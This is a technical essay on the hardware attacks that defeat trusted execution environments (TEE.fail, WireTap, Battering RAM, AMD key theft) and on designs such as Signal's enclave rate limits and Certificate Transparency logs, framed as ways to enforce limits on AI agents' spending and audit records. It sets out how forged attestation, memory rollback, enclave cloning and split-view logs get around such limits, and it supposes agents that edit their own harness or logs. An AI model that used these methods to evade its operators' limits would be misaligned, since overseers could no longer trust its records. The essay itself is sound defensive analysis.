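*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that Intel's arrangement gives little protection against someone who can open the server. The team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC, disclosed the attack in October 2025 and published it at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They observed the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the type used in current servers. Their second-hand equipment cost less than $1,000, while an earlier estimate for such a set-up was about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which an operator has on a machine it owns.

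TEE.fail broke the assumption that encryption hides memory from anyone who can watch it. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so some patterns remain visible. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel changed the design to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Most agents would need an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine, which depends on that larger memory, so going back to the old design would be hard.

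The stolen keys came from machines that Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate", its highest status, so a verifier that required every security update would still have accepted the forgeries. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes. It also says that one forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest level. A bank that compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected that report, but the forgers could have chosen values that matched.

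Chuang and colleagues then tried the keys on BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. BuilderNet relies on TDX so that its users don't have to trust whoever runs each machine. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could read its secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They used a test instance, according to the Ritual engineer's review, but the real service handles millions of dollars a month.

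The attack also undermines Nvidia's GPU attestation, without needing a key from Nvidia's hardware. A GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and in its secure mode, but the verifier relies on the CPU's report to establish that the two belong to the same machine. The researchers used a forged TDX report to present a GPU report from another computer as their own, and ran a language model's front end with no enclave protection. Systems that attest a model's training history with TDX and an Nvidia H100, such as PAL*M, depend on the same pairing of CPU and GPU reports.

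On AMD's newest servers, the researchers recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. This is still serious for an agent whose protected layer holds a payment credential. A thief could use the stolen credential from any computer, bypassing the payment counter, while the agent's own machine continued to produce genuine attestation reports.

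### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory preceded TEE.fail by a few weeks. One of them, WireTap, came from the same two universities. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack extracted an SGX attestation key with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers used a forged attestation report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and received the seed from which the network derives its secrets.

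Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is cheaper still, at under 50 euros according to KU Leuven. It can also change memory, whereas WireTap and TEE.fail only observe it.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Hardware affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Theft of an attestation key; forged SGX reports |
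| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Reading, corruption or replay of protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Theft of Intel's keys; forged SGX and TDX reports; theft of secrets from AMD virtual machines |

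The Hacker News (2025) quotes the Battering RAM researchers on replay, which restores old contents to memory. Replay rolls back a running enclave, which threatens a rate limit more directly than a leaked key does. The measured code would be unchanged and the report genuine, but the enclave's count of payments could be lower than the number made.

Intel (2025) points to an optional integrity check on its recent server processors that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The check wouldn't stop TEE.fail, which doesn't alter the memory's contents.

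### The makers' position on physical attacks

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its enclaves don't promise to resist such physical attacks, and Intel declined to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same view and states that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

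A maker may still act on an attack it considers "out of scope". In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a different attack that also needs physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. After an earlier attack by the KU Leuven team, AMD added a memory check at start-up and included the result in the attestation report. AMD could make both repairs in firmware.

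Asad and colleagues, who work for a company in this market, argue that the new attacks confirm that the makers were right to exclude physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues reply that many products use enclaves so that customers needn't trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. Companies that build on enclaves have often defended this by arguing that physical attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment. That argument is hard to maintain now that researchers have carried out an attack with second-hand parts and a soldering iron.

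The makers are right about what they promised, but a verifier can't tell from a standard report whether the promise applies. Intel advises anyone relying on a report to understand how well the machine is physically protected. The report identifies the processor, its firmware and the software, but gives no evidence of who can open the case. The WireTap paper goes further than Intel and recommends that networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes.

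The promise is probably reliable in a large cloud data centre. The Ritual engineer's review describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. An outsider would struggle to attach anything to a server there, so the remaining risk is someone who already works in the building.

### AMD's root secret, taken by software alone

Physical security doesn't prevent key theft that can be done entirely in software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used such an attack to extract the root signing secret from AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) server processors. The attacker needs full administrative control of the host and the ability to change or downgrade the firmware stored on the motherboard. Administrators can often change that firmware remotely, through the small management computer built into most servers. An earlier attack, in 2021, extracted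 the same kind of secret but required interfering with the processor's power supply, which usually means opening the case.

The root secret is more valuable than an ordinary attestation key because of how AMD protects against old firmware. Each version of the firmware receives its own secret, from which the processor derives the signing key. In simplified form, for a single layer of firmware, the secret for version *v* is

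kᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(r)

where r is the root secret, H is a hash function and the exponent is the number of times the processor applies it. Version 10 gets the root secret hashed 245 times, and version 11 gets it hashed 244 times. Hashing version 11's secret once more gives version 10's, but nobody can practically reverse the hash to get from 10 to 11. An attacker who takes over an old, flawed version therefore can't sign as a newer one.

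All of this assumes that even badly compromised firmware cannot reach r, but Shen and Qin showed that on Milan it can. Anyone who has r can compute the secret for every version and forge a report that lists the latest firmware.

After its audit, WhatsApp's app began comparing the firmware levels in the attestation report and the certificate. This check can't detect a forger who holds a Milan root secret, because both sets of levels would be recent and would match.

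In January 2026, Shen and Qin reported the first part of the attack, a way to run their own code on the security processor. They reported the second part, the theft of the root secret, in April. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls the first part a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it isn't possible on later firmware. AMD told the researchers that the second part needed no action because it depends on the first.

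That reply isn't very convincing. The attacker in Shen and Qin's threat model can reinstall old firmware, and the first code a Milan processor runs can't be changed and doesn't prevent this. The 2021 mitigation worked for SEV-SNP users because a verifier could see from the report that a machine was running old firmware. Once an attacker has the root secret, the verifier can't trust the firmware version in the report.

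Shen and Qin demonstrated the theft only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. For that generation, it undermines the usual defence against physical attacks, because it assumes only the hostile host that SEV-SNP is meant to resist. It also weakens AMD's standard remedy for firmware flaws, which is to release an update with a higher version number that verifiers can require. Shen and Qin's proposed repairs include write protection in the hardware and changes to the permanent start-up code, which would mainly help future processors. A cautious verifier would probably stop accepting Milan processors.

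### Tying a report to a known machine

The maker's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip, so a verifier can still trace a forged report to the chip whose key was stolen. The proposed remedies use this link to let a verifier refuse any chip that no trusted organisation vouches for, though they don't prevent theft.

Several months before TEE.fail, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) suggested that cloud providers publish the identifiers of their processors. Google now offers this for TDX. A verifier can check whether a chip belongs to Google by sending a single request to a public registry, according to Flashbots, a blockchain research company that has added the check to its own software.

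*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) defines Proof of Cloud as any cryptographic proof that an attested program runs on hardware in a known provider's facility. The paper compares two ways of producing one. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the provider signs a statement that its inventory includes a chip with a given identifier, and the verifier matches that identifier against the attestation report. This method is simple, but it provides no evidence about the host's software.

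*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Data Center Execution Assurance, a design that adds evidence from a TPM certified by the provider. The enclave and the TPM both record measurements of the same start-up, and the enclave's report includes a hash of the TPM's attestation key. The verifier checks that the two sets of evidence agree. This is meant to stop someone from pairing an enclave report from a basement with a TPM report from a data centre. On machines where the customer also controls the hypervisor, the design checks that too. *Proof of Cloud* proves the design's main property in a formal model and describes an implementation on Google's TDX servers. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's enclaves, which lack registers that software can extend while the virtual machine runs.

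*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a more general approach, in which an organisation issues its own certificate for each of its chips. The verifier performs ordinary attestation and then checks that the chip in the report is the one in the organisation's certificate. A key stolen from another machine fails this check because the chip maker's certificate names a different chip. If the organisation sells a server or suspects a break-in, it can withdraw its certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

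Sakurai's prototype supports SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, which was available only in emulation. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel hardware, compared with the 300 to 550 milliseconds Sakurai cites for obtaining the TPM's report in Data Center Execution Assurance.

### The trust that each remedy puts back

Proof of Cloud requires customers to trust the data centre company again, although for fewer things than before. The verifier has to trust the company to keep attackers away from the machines, maintain an accurate inventory and issue correct certificates, but doesn't have to trust its host software. Rezabek and colleagues defend this by arguing that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation than it could gain. That seems reasonable for a large cloud company with many customers, but less so for a small one with a single important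 client.

The proof also describes the inventory at a single moment. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest provider could take an endorsed machine out of the building, and the machine would keep producing acceptable evidence until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its records. Short expiry times would limit how long this could continue.

With TEE Anchor, the verifier trusts whichever organisation signed the certificate. Sakurai makes that organisation responsible for its own physical security and doesn't consider attackers who can reach its machines. So if the company running an agent certifies its own servers, a bank learns that the servers belong to the company but gets no protection from the company itself.

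All these remedies work best when stealing a key requires physical access. An intruder with remote control of a Milan host could take the root secret from an endorsed machine even inside a well-guarded building. Sakurai assumes that a verifier can detect known firmware flaws through attestation, but a stolen root secret prevents this, so an endorsement doesn't make a Milan report safe to accept.

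### Who is in a position to steal a key

These attacks matter little if the operator and the host are honest and only the agent is untrusted. An agent confined to a virtual machine has no physical access to the host and no control of its firmware, as long as the operator never gives it credentials for the host or its management computer. A genuine report is then still good evidence of which protected layer the machine loaded, no matter how often the agent has edited the rest of its harness.

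A stranger could still take a key from their own server and pose as the customer's approved agent. The bank can prevent this by accepting reports only from chips that the customer has registered. TEE Anchor suits this case well, because the customer is honest and wants the bank to recognise its machines.

Attestation offers much less protection when the operator is the one being checked. An operator that keeps the server on its own premises already has the physical access and the control of the operating system that TEE.fail requires. The attack then takes some skill and less than $1,000, which is little compared with what a company might gain by exceeding a limit on payments or trades. A report from such a machine therefore gives a bank that suspects the operator little more assurance than the operator's own claim.

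The obvious defense is to have someone other than the operator host the machine. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes using enclaves to check private software, recommends that a party with no reason to cheat either side host them. A bank could require the operator to rent from such a host and to supply a Proof of Cloud. Amazon's Nitro has a version of this protection built in, since only Amazon can issue a Nitro report. This makes Nitro a sensible choice for Proof-of-Guardrail, where users doubt the agent's developer, although according to the Ritual engineer's review it lacks the memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide.

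Using several hosts can help if the host is also under suspicion. The same review argues that integrity improves as more independent operators run the same program, because one honest operator can expose a difference. Secrecy gets worse, since each added host could leak a secret. A bank might ask two unrelated hosts to run the payment counter and refuse an order if their counts disagree. This would work for a short program that always gives the same result, but not for a whole agent, whose model may answer the same request differently each time.

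An AI company that runs its agents in its own data centres is the hardest case. A Proof of Cloud issued by that company would confirm that the machine is in its building, which would not reassure a regulator who suspects the company. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations. It adds a machine only after a majority vote, based on evidence that can include a visit by members or a tamper-evident radio tag. Sakurai considers this costly compared with a certificate that an organisation can issue to itself, but a regulator who doubts the company would probably want an outsider to have seen the machine.

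## Signal's PIN recovery, a rate limit enforced in attested enclaves

A genuine report from a well-guarded machine still leaves doubt about an agent's rate limit, because it identifies the program that keeps the count without showing what the count is. The messaging app Signal has faced this problem for millions of users. Its Secure Value Recovery service lets people recover account data with a short PIN, and enclaves running public code allow only a few guesses. Signal designed the service so that even its own staff, who run it, can't exceed the limit.

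### Why the number of guesses matters

A PIN restores a user's profile, settings, contacts and block list on a new phone, but not old messages. Signal requires at least four digits, and a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. Code that Signal (2023) wrote for its iPhone app sets the maximum at ten attempts. If PINs are random, an attacker who uses all ten succeeds with probability

10 / 10,000 = 1 / 1,000

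The real chance is probably higher, since many people choose memorable numbers. With unlimited guesses, the attacker always succeeds. Signal's app slows each guess by running the PIN through a deliberately slow calculation, but even at one second per guess, trying all 10,000 values would take less than three hours.

Signal therefore has to stop attackers from testing guesses on their own computers. In the original design, which jlund (2019), in *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*, set out on Signal's blog, the phone computes the user's master key from two parts:

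master key = HMAC(c₁, c₂)

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message. The phone derives c₁ from the PIN and stores c₂, a random 256-bit number, in an enclave. The enclave releases c₂ only to someone who presents a value derived from the right PIN, and it counts failed attempts. Without c₂, an attacker can't tell whether a guessed PIN is right.

### How the app checks the enclave

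Each release of the app contains the enclave measurements and server settings that it will accept. The app asks the server for an attestation report and drops the connection if any measurement or setting differs (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024, *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*).

Outsiders can also check which code the approved measurement corresponds to. Signal's *Secure Value Recovery Service v2/3* gives instructions for rebuilding the Intel SGX enclave from public source code and comparing the result with the measurement in the app. Anyone who can read the code can therefore confirm that the approved program enforces a guess limit. Outsiders couldn't do this with Meta's images for WhatsApp.

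Administrators can't bypass the limit by installing a program that lacks it, because a server shares data only with servers that have the same measurement. When Signal releases a new version, each phone recovers its own secret from the old servers and stores it on the new ones. An app update takes about 90 days to reach everyone, so both versions run in the meantime. A payment counter could follow the same rule, but its old and new versions would have to divide one budget between them.

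### Keeping the count

Signal keeps the guess counts and the secrets only in the enclave's memory. If the enclave saved the counts to disk, even encrypted, an operator could use up the guesses and then restore an earlier copy of the disk to reset the counts. A power cut erases the enclave's memory, so several servers have to hold the same data.

However, extra servers can give an attacker more guesses. If the servers updated one another with a delay, a malicious operator could isolate 1,000 of them and make ten guesses on each, for a total of 10,000, enough to try every four-digit PIN. Signal could make every server confirm every guess, but then a single crash would stop the service. If the operator could tell the other servers to ignore a missing one, the operator could make extra guesses on the missing server.

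Signal chose Raft, a consensus protocol in which the servers elect a leader and keep a shared log. A guess takes effect only after a majority of the servers have stored it, so an isolated server can't answer guesses.

Ordinary Raft isn't designed for servers whose memory an attacker can return to an earlier state, as Battering RAM can. Connell and colleagues modified it to tolerate up to *s* rolled-back servers at once. With *m* servers in the group, the number that must agree is

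q = ⌊(m + s) / 2⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Signal's production system used seven servers with *s* = 2, so five had to agree. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three servers. If an attacker rolls back two of those, the third still has the latest count and rejects a log that contradicts it. Ordinary Raft needs only four out of seven, and two groups of four might share a single server. The cost of the larger group is that the service can survive two crashed servers instead of three.

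The researchers also linked the log entries with hashes, added a second round of confirmation, and proved the protocol safe in a formal model as long as the attacker rolls back no more than *s* servers. The attestation report includes *s*, so an app can check how much protection it is getting. The implementation assumed that an attacker can restore memory only in whole pages, but some recent enclaves are vulnerable to changes as small as 16 bytes. Connell and colleagues describe a fix and estimate that it would add at most 36.6 milliseconds to a request.

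Signal says it would rather discard every secret than expose one. Because the counts and the secrets are in the same memory, a failure that erases the counts also erases the secrets. This rarely harms users, because their phones normally keep a copy and can store it again. By contrast, a restart resets an ordinary payment counter to zero but leaves the payment credential working. Keeping the credential and the count together in memory would fix this, but a restart would then stop all payments until the bank issued a new credential.

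### Three makers' hardware, then one

The design that Connell and colleagues published in 2024, called SVR3, spread each secret over three groups of servers: Intel SGX on Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP on Google's and Nitro on Amazon's. The phone had to get an answer from all three groups to test a PIN. Each group deleted its part of the secret after a fixed number of uses, without learning whether the guesses were right. If *n* is the number of groups, *t* the number that an attacker can control without learning the secret, and *u* the uses that each group allows, the number of guesses is at most

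⌊nu / (t + 1)⌋

With three groups, *t* = 2 and ten uses each, the limit is 30/3, or ten guesses. If answers from any two groups were enough, *t* would be 1 and the same counters would allow 15. The same arithmetic applies to an agent with three separate counters of 100 payments each. The agent is limited to 100 payments only if every payment needs approval from all three, and it can make 300 if any one can approve a payment.

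SVR3 cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and storing or recovering a key took about a third of a second. Outsiders could rebuild the Intel and Amazon versions but not the AMD one, so they had to inspect its published disk image.

Signal has since withdrawn SVR3. According to the release notes for the library that Signal's apps share, reproduced in openSUSE's *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal* (2026), Signal disconnected SVR3 from the apps in a version packaged in January 2025 and removed it in one packaged that April. Signal also deleted the matching login field from its server code on 31 January 2025. Signal gives no reason in the release notes. It was still updating the production enclave for SVR2, the earlier version, in February 2026. *Forward Secrecy for Signal Secure Backups* (Connell, 2026) describes a new deployment of the same system to protect message backups.

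SVR2 uses the modified Raft protocol but runs only on Intel SGX, so its rate limit again depends on one maker's hardware. Researchers have already stolen attestation keys from that hardware. In *Deploying decryption oracles for fun and non-profit*, Gupta, Kaptchuk and Miers (2026) warn that some backup designs depend on keys held by a few enclave makers, and that a compromise of those keys would be catastrophic. The split across makers gave better protection, and an agent's designer could still copy it from the published code.

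### Old states and extra copies

Most enclave programs save data to disk. SGX encrypts it with a key that depends on the processor and the program, so another machine can't read it. But the encryption doesn't show whether a file is the latest version. An operator can give the enclave an older file, and the enclave will decrypt it and continue from a lower count of PIN guesses.

A hardware counter that can only increase prevents this. Each time the program saves its data, it advances the counter and stores the new value with the data. When it restarts, it rejects any file whose stored value is lower than the counter's.

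Such a counter doesn't necessarily prevent cloning, in which an operator runs several copies of the same enclave at once. SGX doesn't limit the number of copies, and Intel acknowledges that it has no way to tell them apart. Suppose a program limited to 100 payments has made 90 and checks the hardware counter only when it starts. If two copies start together, both read the latest count, 90, and each allows ten more, for a total of 110.

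Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. Eleven of these had no protection against rollback or cloning, and the other three used hardware counters that stopped only rollback. Seven of the 14 never saved any data, which made them immune to rollback but not to cloning. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, extended the analysis and found that 64.3% of the databases were vulnerable. They say such attacks can defeat limits on password guesses and balances in payment programs, among other things. The survey covers published designs, many of them academic, so the share of vulnerable commercial products could be quite different.

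The defences all have drawbacks:

| Defence | What it prevents | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | Restarting from an old file | SGX programs in the cloud don't have one; TPM counters can be slow |
| ROTE (2017) | Rollback and cloning, by keeping a counter across enclaves on several machines | Needs a trusted administrator to set up the group |
| Narrator | Rollback and cloning, by similar means | Replaces the administrator with a blockchain |
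| Nimble (2023) | Rollback of stored data, using a replicated ledger | Doesn't cover physical rollback of memory |
| CloneBuster (2023) | Undetected copies on one machine | Needs a separate defence against rollback |

ROTE and Narrator need outside help because an operator could clone the group of enclaves while setting it up. Briongos and Soriente's CloneBuster lets an enclave detect copies of itself from the way they compete for the processor's cache. It reached an F1 score of up to 0.999 and slowed programs by at most 4%. It wouldn't detect a copy on another machine, so it suits programs that depend on data saved on one processor.

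Signal's design largely avoids the cloning problem. A second group of servers running the same program would start with empty memory and have no secrets to guess. A new server can get the data only by joining the existing group, and is then included in the shared count. The same approach would work for an agent if the bank gave the agent's payment credential to only one group of enclaves.

### Where to keep an agent's limit

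| Where the count is | If the agent edits its harness | If the operator is dishonest | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | The agent can change the limit | The operator can change it too | Any action, while the code is intact |
| An attested enclave | The limit holds if the enclave controls something the agent needs | It holds if the hardware is sound and the design prevents rollback and cloning | Actions that require the enclave's approval |
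| The outside service | The limit holds | It holds if the service treats all copies as one customer | Requests to that service |

A limit in the agent's own process helps prevent mistakes, such as a loop that keeps calling an expensive model. But it can't assure an outsider of anything if the agent can rewrite it. Moving the limit into a protected layer, as with the Infinity Machine's spending cap, prevents the agent from changing it, but the operator still can.

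An outside service is the best place to enforce a limit when it can see every request that matters, as a bank can when it issues single-use payment tokens. But no bank can enforce a total across several banks or see the commands an agent runs on its own machine.

To limit an agent's total payments across services, an attested enclave could hold the credentials for all the services and approve each payment. The agent's copies would share one count because they would all depend on the same group of enclaves. The delay should be acceptable for payments. In Connell and colleagues' tests with servers in the same region and 100 simultaneous requests, a recovery took 32 to 98 milliseconds on average, depending on the hardware. That might be too slow for an agent that makes thousands of small tool calls, but its designer could have the enclave grant approvals in batches.

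A daily limit requires someone to decide when a new day begins, a problem Signal doesn't have. If the enclave took the time from the operator's machine, the operator could start tomorrow's allowance early. SVR3 let the user's phone renew the allowance of guesses. Similarly, a customer or bank could renew an agent's allowance each morning with a signed message, so the enclave would need no clock.

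Any hard limit also lets other people block a user's access by using up the limit. Signal makes users prove control of their phone number by text message before they can guess a PIN, so strangers can't use up someone else's attempts. An enclave that counts an agent's payments would likewise have to authenticate the agent before counting a payment against the limit.

Signal couldn't leave the count of PIN guesses to an ordinary server, because the limit also has to restrain the company that runs the service. Connell and colleagues point out that a provider's usual rate limiting restricts only outsiders. The same problem arises when an AI company's agents use its own models and machines. No independent service receives the agents' requests, so a regulator who wanted to verify a limit on them would need a counter that the company couldn't reset.

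## Certificate Transparency, a public append-only log, and its failures

Whoever keeps an agent's audit record can usually edit it, so the record has the same weakness as a counter that the company can reset. Web browsers faced a similar problem because the companies that vouch for websites' identities kept their own records, and outsiders could not tell whether those records were complete. Browsers now require these companies to enter website certificates in public logs, which outsiders can check for changes and deletions. This system, Certificate Transparency, has run for more than a decade, long enough to show how such logs fail.

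### The break-in at DigiNotar

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate containing its name and public key, signed by a certificate authority. Each browser trusts a list of authorities, any of which can issue a certificate for any site. A break-in at one small authority can therefore endanger the users of every website.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, according to the security firm Fox-IT's investigation, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). For weeks, someone used one of these certificates to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and believed by the end of the month that it had contained it. But it had missed the Google certificate, which became public only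 when somebody posted it online on 28 August.

Investigators couldn't determine from DigiNotar's own logs how many false certificates existed. The intruder had taken over all eight servers that issued certificates. Those servers also stored most of the logs, and the investigators found evidence of tampering. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing, so every certificate from the affected servers had to be revoked. An auditor faces much the same problem with an agent that can edit its own audit log, even if the agent never does.

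The break-in led to Certificate Transparency, first specified two years later in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013). The logs let a website's owner find a false certificate and have it revoked, but they don't stop an authority from issuing one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) adds that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

### A Merkle tree with four entries

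A Merkle tree lets a log operator prove that nothing has changed by sending readers a proof much shorter than the whole log, which can have tens of millions of entries. As dm-verity does with blocks of data, the operator hashes the entries and then the hashes, here in pairs, until a single root hash represents the entire log.

We can build a small tree by hand using the two-digit hash H from the measured boot example, which multiplies the joined number by 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the log's four entries are 20, 35, 50 and 81.

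| Level | Calculation |
|---|---|
| One hash per entry | H(00 ‖ 20) = 43, H(00 ‖ 35) = 51, H(00 ‖ 50) = 59, H(00 ‖ 81) = 82 |
| One hash per pair | H(43 ‖ 51) = 96, H(59 ‖ 82) = 67 |
| Root hash | H(96 ‖ 67) = 60 |

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose a reader has only the root hash, 60, and wants to check that the third entry is 50. The log sends two hashes, 82 and 96. The reader hashes the entry to get 59, combines it with 82 to get 67, and combines 96 with that to get 60, which matches the root hash. If the operator had changed the entry to 51, the same steps would give 22.

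A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log begins with everything in an older one. For example, a reader saved the root, 96, when the log had two entries. The log now sends 67, and the reader calculates H(96 ‖ 67) = 60. This matches the new root, so the log still begins with the same two entries.

A reader who saved the root at three entries, H(96 ‖ 59) = 04, needs a longer proof consisting of 59, 82 and 96. Hashing 96 with 59 gives the old root. Hashing 59 with 82 gives 67, and hashing 96 with 67 gives the new root.

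Real logs use a full-length hash such as SHA-256. They also put different prefixes on entries and pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 such levels, so the proof has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds 32 bytes. A consistency proof for the 2²⁰-entry log needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

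An outsider would also need a consistency proof to check Exo's storage contract, which requires each new history to begin with the entire old one. A bank could save the root hash of the agent's history after each payment and ask for a consistency proof before the next. If the operator had rolled the history back and added different entries, no valid proof would exist. The bank wouldn't need to see any other entry in the history.

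### Tree heads and receipts

A log's operator regularly signs a tree head, which contains the root hash, the number of entries and the time. The signature prevents the operator from later denying what the log contained. Programs called monitors download all the entries, rebuild the tree and compare its root hash with the signed one. If the hashes differ, the monitor has signed evidence of a fault.

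Rebuilding and signing the tree for every new certificate would make websites wait. The log therefore immediately returns a receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay. The authority usually puts the receipts into the certificate, so a browser can check their signatures without contacting the log.

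A receipt is weaker than an inclusion proof because it is only a promise, which the operator may break. Laurie and colleagues calculate that even with an honest operator, someone could use a false certificate for up to twice the maximum merge delay before it became available for inspection, because the log's latest tree head may already be as old as that delay.

### Split views, gossip and witnesses

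A dishonest operator can also create a split view by keeping two trees. It could show a victim's browser a tree that includes a false certificate and show everyone else a tree without it. Both trees could grow correctly from then on, so neither the victim nor the monitors would find an error in the proofs they received. A forked agent could cause a similar problem, since its two copies might show different banks different histories, each of which properly extends the same past.

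Readers can detect a split view by exchanging the tree heads they have received, which is called gossip. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator signed two versions of the log. But the standard for version 2.0 doesn't define how readers should gossip, and it says they must therefore trust each log to some extent. Privacy is one difficulty, because a browser that queries a log about a certificate reveals which website its user visited. Gossip also detects a split view only after it has happened, and a victim whose connection the attacker controls may never reach anyone with the other version.

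Witnesses compare tree heads before readers rely on them. A witness is a server, run by someone independent of the log, that stores the last tree head it approved and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The specification *tlog cosignature* describes how readers can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

If readers require signatures from five of seven witnesses, any two groups of five share at least three members, so an operator would need at least three dishonest or compromised witnesses to get two conflicting trees approved. This holds only if all readers choose from the same seven witnesses. If a bank and an auditor relied on entirely different witnesses, the operator could show each set of witnesses a different tree.

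Witnesses don't check whether the entries are true or acceptable. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that a witness to a log of device firmware can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. A log with excellent witnesses can still contain false certificates or unauthorised payments that nobody has read.

### What was in use by 2026

According to Encryption Consulting, Chrome began requiring logging in 2015 for certificates with extra identity checks and extended the rule to most new certificates in 2018. Chrome now requires receipts from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three logs for one valid for longer, and the receipts must come from at least two operators. Firefox has enforced a similar rule on desktop computers since version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*), and Mozilla's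 *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that the Android version followed.

For these browsers, receipts from several operators reduce the risk of a split view, because an authority could hide a false certificate from the monitors only if at least two log operators cooperated or it stole their keys. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a Google program that tests in nearly real time whether logs are available, include the certificates they should and stay consistent. Engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

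If a copy of Chrome hasn't received a new list of approved logs for 70 days, it stops enforcing the Certificate Transparency requirement, so that it doesn't reject certificates from logs missing from its old list. Anyone who copied this design for agents would need to decide whether an out-of-date verifier should accept unlogged actions or block everything. For payments, blocking is probably safer.

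Witnesses are more common in newer logs for software and keys. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explains that readers of these logs check inclusion proofs instead of receipts and are better protected against split views. The party that produces the entries typically also runs the log, so these logs are a closer match for an AI company recording its own agents. But witnesses are still fairly scarce. Transparency.dev's page about Google's witnesses describes staging servers that are running and a production service still in preparation. IPng Networks, a small network company, lists witnesses it offers as a courtesy in *Certificate Transparency*.

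Website certificates may eventually move closer to this model. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard, would make logging part of issuing a certificate instead of a separate step.

### An exposed signing key and a flipped bit

On 2 May 2020, an attacker broke into the system that managed DigiCert's CT2 log. The attacker used newly disclosed flaws in Salt, a program for managing servers, and could reach DigiCert's management server because it was open to the public internet. *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) reports that the attacker could have obtained the log's signing key. DigiCert doubted that this had happened but could not rule it out, so it assumed that the attacker had the key.

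Someone with the key could have signed receipts for certificates that never entered the log. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) says the company didn't believe anyone had misused the key. DigiCert stopped accepting new entries on 3 May, and Chrome retired the log on 19 May. Older certificates kept working because each also had a receipt from at least one other approved log. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explains that removing the log from Chrome completely would have made millions of certificates fail. He adds that Chrome can't distinguish accidents from deliberate misbehaviour, so it treats almost every log incident as deliberate.

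A stolen server attestation key would usually do more damage, because a bank that checks a single attestation report has nothing to compare it with, whereas Chrome had a second receipt from another log. Requiring evidence from two independent parties takes more work, but one of them can then fail without defeating the check.

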